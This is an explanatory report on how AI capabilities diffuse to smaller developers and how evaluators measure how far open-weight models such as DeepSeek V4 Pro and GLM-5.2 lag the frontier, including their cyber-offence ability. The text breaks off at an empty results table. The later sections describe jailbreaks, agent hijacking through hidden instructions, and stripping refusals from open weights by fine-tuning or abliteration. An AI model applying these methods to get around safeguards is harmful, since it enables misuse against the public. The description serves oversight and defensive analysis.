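# How the spread of AI agent capabilities to smaller developers complicates monitoring of the frontier

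## How AI capabilities spread, and what monitoring means

A small number of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other developers, with less money and fewer chips, usually build systems that can do the same things some months later, and still more developers follow. Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or run a system of a given capability from its first developer to others. It makes AI capabilities harder to track, especially for governments that worry about abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen. A government can learn a good deal about five companies by talking to them, but this works badly with several hundred.

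The frontier is the highest level of capability any model has reached by a given date. People who compare models normally count only publicly released ones, because outsiders can test those, but the leading companies often run stronger models in-house. The lag is the time between the first model reaching a given level and a later developer's model reaching it.

### How a developer builds a model

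A current AI model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that the work requires. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but has not yet been adapted for a particular use.

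Post-training is all the training after that point. A developer may fine-tune the base model on chosen examples, such as samples of legal drafting, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes much less compute than pretraining, but often a lot of human labour. Since early 2025, post-training and letting models compute for longer before they answer have accounted for a growing share of the improvement in leading systems.

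An agent uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. A model on its own only responds to prompts, so an agent also needs a scaffold, which is software around the model that provides, for example, a web browser, a memory, a way to run code and repeated attempts at a hard step. A better scaffold or more computation at the time of use can improve the whole system's performance without changing the model's weights. A model's capability is therefore hard to define, because it depends on what somebody has built around it.

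Access to the weights matters just as much. With a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and never hold the weights, though some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers don't release the training data and code. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. After an open release, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

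### Four routes to a capability that someone else had first

A smaller developer can train its own model from scratch more cheaply than the pioneer did, because it gets more computation for each dollar and can borrow published methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs every developer needs as data, algorithms and compute, plus people who know how to combine them. This is still the expensive route, since building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

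Post-training an open-weight model is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, because somebody else has already paid for the pretraining. The developer can spend its whole budget on the one thing it wants the model to do well, such as programming.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, including its worked reasoning where the developer can see it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model, and DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model with outputs from R1, not counting the cost of pretraining. The teacher can be a closed-weight model, because the student's developer needs only its answers. Distillation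 cannot push the frontier forward by itself, since it requires a teacher that is already at the frontier.

Finally, a developer can skip training and build a scaffold around a model it rents from another company. This gives it access to frontier-level ability from the day the model goes on sale. The developer contributes the tools, the prompts and the software that checks and retries the model's work.

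In practice, developers combine these methods. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model on answers from a stronger closed one and sell the result inside its own scaffold. An outsider who sees only the product will struggle to tell whether its capabilities come mainly from the original model, the fine-tuning or the scaffold.

### Why training gets cheaper, and who gains from it

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce compute efficiency, the relationship between the money a developer spends on training compute and the performance of the resulting model. It has two components. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and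 algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. Performance is therefore *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), where *i* is the investment in dollars, *h* is the hardware function and *a* is the algorithmic one. Both functions rise over time, so the same investment buys better performance each year.

Pilz and colleagues identify two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance over time, which benefits every developer, including the richest. On a graph of performance against investment, the two effects are the same shift of the curve, seen as a move to the left (access) or a move up (performance).

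Suppose a large investor trains the first model with some capability X. After further efficiency gains, a mid-sized company can afford X, and eventually so can a research group with very little money. By then the large investor may have reached a more advanced capability Y. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before many others can reproduce X the critical period. If X is dangerous, governments have this period to prepare for it.

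The argument makes three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) spell out in the peer-reviewed version of their paper: each developer keeps its spending constant, all developers share equally in efficiency gains, and each can use only the models it trains itself. None of these fits the industry very well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year, which widens the leaders' advantage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) presents evidence that a meaningful part of the gain in algorithmic efficiency is proprietary, so diffusion may be slower than people often assume. The third assumption matters most here, but it leads to an underestimate of diffusion. Developers can also post-train an open-weight model, distill a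 stronger one or rent one, so the access effect describes only those that train from scratch. For the others, diffusion can be much faster than falling training costs would suggest.

Estimates of how fast costs are falling vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Better algorithms also reduce the pretraining compute needed for a given capability, and the standard older estimate, from data up to 2023, was a threefold fall each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives much higher figures. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the analysis fitted a trend line for each capability level to the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year,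 and a weighted average gave 60-fold. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for chips, the older estimate implies that a training run costing $100 million could be matched a year later for about $22 million, and the 16-fold estimate implies about $4 million.

The higher figures may overstate the trend. If the method counts only the compute that went into the new model, a developer that distilled a stronger model will look more efficient than it was. The cost of matching old, small models has also fallen more slowly. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying he can now train a model for about $73 that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, including savings from better chips.

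Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that the performance effect does not keep the richest developers ahead for good. A language model's prediction error falls with compute along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before. If one developer's spending grows exponentially while another's stays flat, and both get the same improvements in chips and algorithms, the gap between their errors widens for a while, peaks, and then shrinks towards zero.

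A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues qualified this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proving that whether the gap closes depends on how capability is measured. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test with a maximum score of 100, the gap must eventually close. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow (the proof also requires a mild condition on how smoothly the measure grows). If one model completes 98% of its tasks and another 99%, their scores differ by a single point, but the weaker model fails twice as often. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving an error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Users of agents often care about how long a task the system can finish at a tolerable failure rate. That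 length has no upper limit, so the leaders may well keep their lead on it even while standard test scores converge.

### What a monitor wants to know

Monitoring the frontier means finding out, early enough to act, who is developing advanced systems, what the systems can do, what inputs went into them, and who may inspect or stop them. Government testing bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), do part of this work, as do academics and non-profit evaluators.

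Compute has been the best signal of who is developing advanced AI. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, and Sastry and colleagues point out that the supply chain for those chips is very concentrated. A government can require cloud companies to report large customers or keep a register of chips. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the thinking behind such measures the "Big Compute" paradigm, in which few developers matter, their data centres are visible, and their compute is a fair proxy for what their models can do. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of compute rely on the same idea. That idea has always had exceptions, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model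 from the same year.

Kembery defines a small model relative to those of the large frontier laboratories, as one that needs little enough compute to fall below thresholds that governments set with those laboratories in mind, and to be affordable for far more people. "Smaller developer" is also a relative term, meaning one with much less compute, revenue or staff than the largest US laboratories. Z.ai and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, are large companies by most other standards. A developer can also be small by one measure and large by another. A firm that rents its models may own hardly any chips and employ few people, yet have a high valuation and a great many users. A rule based on compute will not cover that firm, though one based on revenue may.

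Outsiders learn what a system can do mainly when its developer releases it. They can then run benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and if the weights are open they can test the model without asking anyone. Before release, a monitor depends on the developer for access. Either way, the results need careful interpretation, because tests do not reliably predict performance in real use, and a score for the bare model may be a poor guide to how the same model performs in a good scaffold.

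To judge what went into a model, a monitor has compute estimates and whatever the company discloses. Barnett gives several reasons to expect training compute to become a weaker guide to capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same amount of compute, developers may learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, and a model can gain ability by computing for longer when it is used, which its training total does not reflect. Disclosure is also patchy, so the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, and least about models that companies use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of these internal models.

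How much of this a monitor can see varies with the route the developer took.

| Route | What a monitor may see | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Chip purchases, cloud contracts, power use; the model once it is out | Data and methods; capabilities before release |
| Post-training an open-weight model | The original model and its scores; the new version, if the developer publishes it | Who downloaded the weights and what they trained them to do |
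| Distilling a stronger model | Unusual patterns of requests, but only for the company that runs a closed teacher | The teacher's share in the result; nearly everything, if the teacher is open-weight |
| Building a scaffold around a rented model | The finished product; the customer's account and usage, for the model's owner | What the model and scaffold can do together; there may be no training run to detect |

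Who has the power to stop a system also varies. A government that controls access to chips can delay a large training run. The owner of a closed-weight model can close a customer's account, which shuts down every agent the customer has built on that model, so a private company has more immediate control here than any regulator. Once a developer has published a model's weights, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, which will deter casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it.

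## DeepSeek V4 Pro: how far behind the frontier is one model?

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026 and published its weights under a licence that allows almost any use. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimated that the model's reasoning was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. *DeepSeek V4*, a review in the newsletter ChinaTalk, called this candid but said the gap felt larger. On 1 May, CAISI published an estimate of about 8 months. CAISI also noted that DeepSeek's benchmark scores, taken at face value, would put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old.

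DeepSeek trained V4 Pro from scratch. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts pretraining compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, the model that CAISI found closest to V4 Pro in ability. In post-training, DeepSeek made its own expert models for separate areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then distilled them into a single model.

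CAISI ran the public weights on cloud servers, so the US government had its own measurements about a week after the release. It still had to decide how to use those measurements to estimate how far the model was behind the frontier.

### From many test scores to one ability scale

Averaging percentages from different benchmarks doesn't work well, because a score of 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one, and many models have not taken the same tests. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating every test taker's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time.

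CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability *p* that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, a model one unit above it has a 73% chance, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. The difference between ability and difficulty, θ − δ, is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual results. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the probability, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies on the scale.

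In this example with invented scores, three closed models, A, B and C, take an easy benchmark and a hard one, while an open-weight model, D, takes only the hard one. For simplicity, all tasks within a benchmark are equally difficult.

| Model | Release | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | January 2025 | 73% | 27% | 1.0 |
| B (closed) | July 2025 | 88% | 50% | 2.0 |
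| C (closed) | January 2026 | 95% | 73% | 3.0 |
| D (open) | April 2026 | not tested | 62% | 2.5 |

Suppose the easy benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A's odds of success there are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A has ability 1. On the hard benchmark A's odds are 27 to 73, with a logarithm of about −1, so that benchmark has difficulty 2. The scores of B and C fit the same difficulties. D's odds on the hard benchmark are 62 to 38, with a logarithm of about 0.5, which puts D at 2.5 on the common scale although it never took the easy test. Real scores never fit this exactly, so the computer finds the abilities and difficulties that give the smallest overall error.

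The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a closely related method. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) modelled whole benchmark scores instead of single tasks, and gave each benchmark a slope α as well as a difficulty *D*. A model of capability *C* should then score σ(α(*C* − *D*)). The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a narrow range of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

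CAISI's published scale resembles chess ratings, with each 400 points representing a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means it had about 14 times the odds of success. On a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

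### From an ability score to a lag in months

The next step is to plot each model's ability against its release date, with one curve for closed models and another for open ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the curves, which is how long ago the closed models passed the level the open ones have just reached. In the invented example, it is the length of a horizontal line drawn left from D, at height 2.5, to the closed curve.

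How far D is behind depends on how one measures the gap. A straight trend line through A, B and C passes 2.5 in October 2025, which puts D six months behind. Counting from the release of B, the best closed model that D has matched, gives nine months. C, the first closed model better than D, came out in January 2026, and counting from then gives three months. If the measurement is too noisy to show that C is better than D, and a statistical tie counts as catching up, D isn't behind at all.

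CAISI estimated a lag of roughly eight months by fitting straight lines through the leading American and Chinese models. It also named GPT-5, then about eight months old, as the closest match for V4 Pro.

Epoch AI's four-month lag is an average for the best open-weight models, not an estimate for V4 Pro. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They recomputed the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months. That change alone removes about half of the difference between Epoch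 AI's figure and CAISI's.

Measuring the vertical distance between the curves, in points, avoids the question of dates. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released a few days before V4 Pro, scored 151.6, just above GPT-5, but its interval of 148 to 159 includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.

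In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, but the increase to four is only weak evidence that the lag has grown. The older analysis covered January 2023 to October 2025 and averaged over levels of capability instead of days. Its unrounded estimate was 3.5 months, and the newer figure is well within its 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tasks probably matters more than the arithmetic. CAISI's results for V4 Pro vary a great deal from one benchmark to another:

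| Benchmark | What the model has to do | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Find the rule behind abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
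| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Judging by the first two rows alone, V4 Pro had practically caught up. DeepSeek's report did not feature the last three benchmarks, where the model did worst, though it could not have reported PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so private benchmarks should measure the lag more accurately. One analysis tested this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds in January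 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The current lag was about 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones, which is close to the split between Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates.

The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers train harder for public tests. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. But hosting could also play a part, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. The private tests also measure different things from the public ones, and include all three of the analysis's reasoning benchmarks. Secrecy doesn't fully explain CAISI's results either, since V4 Pro did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

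The estimated lag also depends on which tasks an evaluator chooses and how it weights them. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The only abstract-reasoning score it published for V4 Pro was on ARC-AGI-2, so this one benchmark may have counted for nearly a fifth of the result. In a September 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. UK AISI found that a later open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind in cyber skills.

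Agent test results also depend on the scaffold and the amount of computation the evaluator allows. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and a fixed budget of a million tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. It counted output tokens in full and the text the model read at a discount. This compares models fairly, but it doesn't show what a determined user could get out of V4 Pro. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens, so such a user could easily afford several times CAISI's budget. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the prompt, the scaffold and the budget. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that changing the scaffold can move a single model's score on that benchmark by up to 30 percentage points, more than the difference between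 V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

The two organisations also measured different gaps. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best models of any kind. V4 Pro is in the trailing group in both comparisons because it is Chinese and open-weight. A closed Chinese model would be in that group only in CAISI's comparison, and an open-weight American model only in Epoch AI's.

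The size of the gap depends on the reference model, which can change overnight. DeepSeek compared V4 Pro's reasoning with that of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at almost the same time as V4 Pro came out. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, a February model, and 460 behind GPT-5.5. The new release more than doubled the gap in points in this comparison, but it didn't change the date when American models first reached V4 Pro's level, which is one reason to prefer measuring the lag in months.

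All of these estimates count only released models. Epoch AI lists this as a second reason its figure may be too low. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival eight months behind the public frontier is eleven months behind the real one. A government preparing for a dangerous ability to spread needs the longer figure, but outsiders usually can't calculate it.

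### Objections to CAISI's method

A few days before V4 Pro came out, Lambert (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, arguing that a single number for the gap doesn't show which abilities the models share. In Lambert's view, Chinese developers can keep up on any test for which they can build or buy a similar training environment, but will struggle in areas such as law and accounting, where training data are harder to get. Lambert also thought that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals, but insisted that their models are genuinely strong.

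The statistics partly support this objection. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, and found that Claude models do better on a coding benchmark, and worse on a visual one, than the general scale predicts. CAISI's sample was also small, at 35 models. *Model or Scaffold?* relays a warning that IRT estimates the properties of test questions poorly with only about 30 test takers. The estimates of the models' abilities are probably less affected, since each draws on many tasks and CAISI used the simplest version of IRT, which has fewer quantities to estimate.

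CAISI took precautions against some of the more obvious complaints. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they have to take its results on trust. CAISI promised a fuller account of its method, and two months later its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added some detail, such as the confidence bands around its trend lines and the decision to fit them only to models from o1 onwards, but did not respond to critics. The assessment's table of results had no abstract-reasoning test, so CAISI's later figures don't measure quite the same thing as its figure for V4 Pro.

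Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, describe CAISI's result as a gap that widens over time. If the two lines have different slopes, the horizontal distance between them depends on where one measures it, so "about 8 months" summarizes a changing quantity.

Other indices can show a much smaller gap. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines about ten benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, which Lambert describes as the most popular basis for comparing open and closed models. Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index in autumn 2026, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

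### How long a task the model can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attempts to measure how long an agent can work without help, which neither CAISI's scale nor the ECI measures directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time, and finds the point where the chance is 50%. An agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, though the agent itself may need much more or much less time. The method resembles IRT, but uses human working time in place of an estimated difficulty.

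Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, and that the frontier's pace of improvement corresponds to the horizon doubling every four to five months. At that pace, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter to a third as long as the frontier model's.

METR reportedly found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model Moonshot released in November 2025, had a time horizon of just under an hour, or about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. This was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then more than eight months old. Kimi K2 Thinking scores almost four points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's general index, so it was further behind as an agent than on general capability.

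CAISI found a similar pattern when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 solved 74%. It also trailed on SWE-Bench Verified, 56% to 63%. DeepSeek's internal agent tests suggest a smaller lag for V4 Pro. It scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old, and close to Opus 4.5, which was five months old, but outsiders can't check those tests.

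An independent measurement of V4 Pro's time horizon would help to settle this. But when the model came out, Kimi K2 Thinking appears to have been the latest Chinese model that METR had measured, and METR warns that its limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases. The measurements also get harder as agents improve, because they require tasks that take people days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those take an expert eight hours or more. Kimi K2 Thinking was measured on the older set, so its time horizon isn't strictly comparable with those measured on the newer one.

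### When frontier performance fits on a home computer

V4 Pro is open to everyone in principle, but very few people can run it at home. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take about 800 gigabytes, while a top consumer graphics card has around 32 gigabytes of memory. Even DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, would need about 140 gigabytes.

Epoch AI therefore measures a separate lag for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025 it found that such models match the frontier's performance within a year. Its list of work on open-weight models, which runs to late October 2026, includes no newer estimate. Its 2025 figure for open-weight models of any size was about three months, so a capability could take up to nine more months to go from running on a server to running on a home computer. During that time most users have to rent machines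 or go through a hosting company, which can see who its customers are and close their accounts.

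## Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: cyber agents a few months behind

Hacking challenges were DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest area in CAISI's tests. On 16 June 2026, less than two months after V4 Pro came out, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2, which did somewhat better on hacking challenges. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

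Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. It has released GLM models since March 2021, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at only $105 million, though revenue had doubled every year since 2022. Investors valued the company at $7 billion when it listed and at about $65 billion six months later.

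A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. Finding a vulnerability, writing a working exploit and moving through a network after breaking in are different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Defenders need most of the same skills, so it is hard to train a model to refuse attackers without also refusing defenders.

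### UK AISI's two kinds of test

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with older closed models. The first test used 70 narrow tasks that tested skills such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

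At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The closest matches were the same when UK AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate zones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled.

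V4 Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a frontier model for hacking even then. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test. UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

| | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.5 |
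| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on "The Last Ones" | Level with Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
| Cost of a full network run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per narrow task (closed match) | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

A full network run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough for about 70 runs with V4 Pro. The extra runs help an attacker if the model fails partly by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. The costs per narrow task are based only on tasks that both models solved every time. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices. UK AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its own costs may have differed.

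UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

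In UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 could therefore trail closed models by only four months and still be much less capable than they are. The study doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

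### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI completed its own assessment on 8 July and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's results on narrow tasks had also been closest to Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure more credible.

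GLM-5.2 was much further behind the newest models. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version and its fix, and scores higher the more control its exploit gains over the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 also solved 39% of the hacking challenges that had given V4 Pro trouble, slightly more than V4 Pro and just over half as many as GPT-5.5.

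Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro. Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had to measure its cyber ability.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. Nothing in those tasks indicated that the user meant harm, and a security tester might ask for the same work. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

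GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document for the agent to follow. None of the publicly known attacks worked. This resistance protects users from outsiders, but it doesn't stop users from misusing the model themselves.

### Why safeguards do not bind once the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests and can also add safeguards outside the model. It can run classifiers that screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can respond the same day.

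Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without any of the outer protections. Only its tendency to refuse remains, and the user can remove that by fine-tuning because it is stored in the weights. Another method, abliteration, finds the internal activity associated with refusals and changes the weights to suppress it.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so its results are a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. Some users may not need to alter the model to get around its refusals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, as saying that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. CAISI found that it resisted public jailbreaks moderately well, but the requests in that test were obviously malicious, and a hacker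 can phrase them differently.

CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. For an attacker who can't get past those safeguards, GLM-5.2 may be closer in practice to a stronger closed model than the capability scores suggest, and the open model could even be more useful.

### GLM-5.3: a stronger model on the same base

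Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model uses the same base model as its predecessor, and every gain comes from post-training. Z.ai reported these results:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
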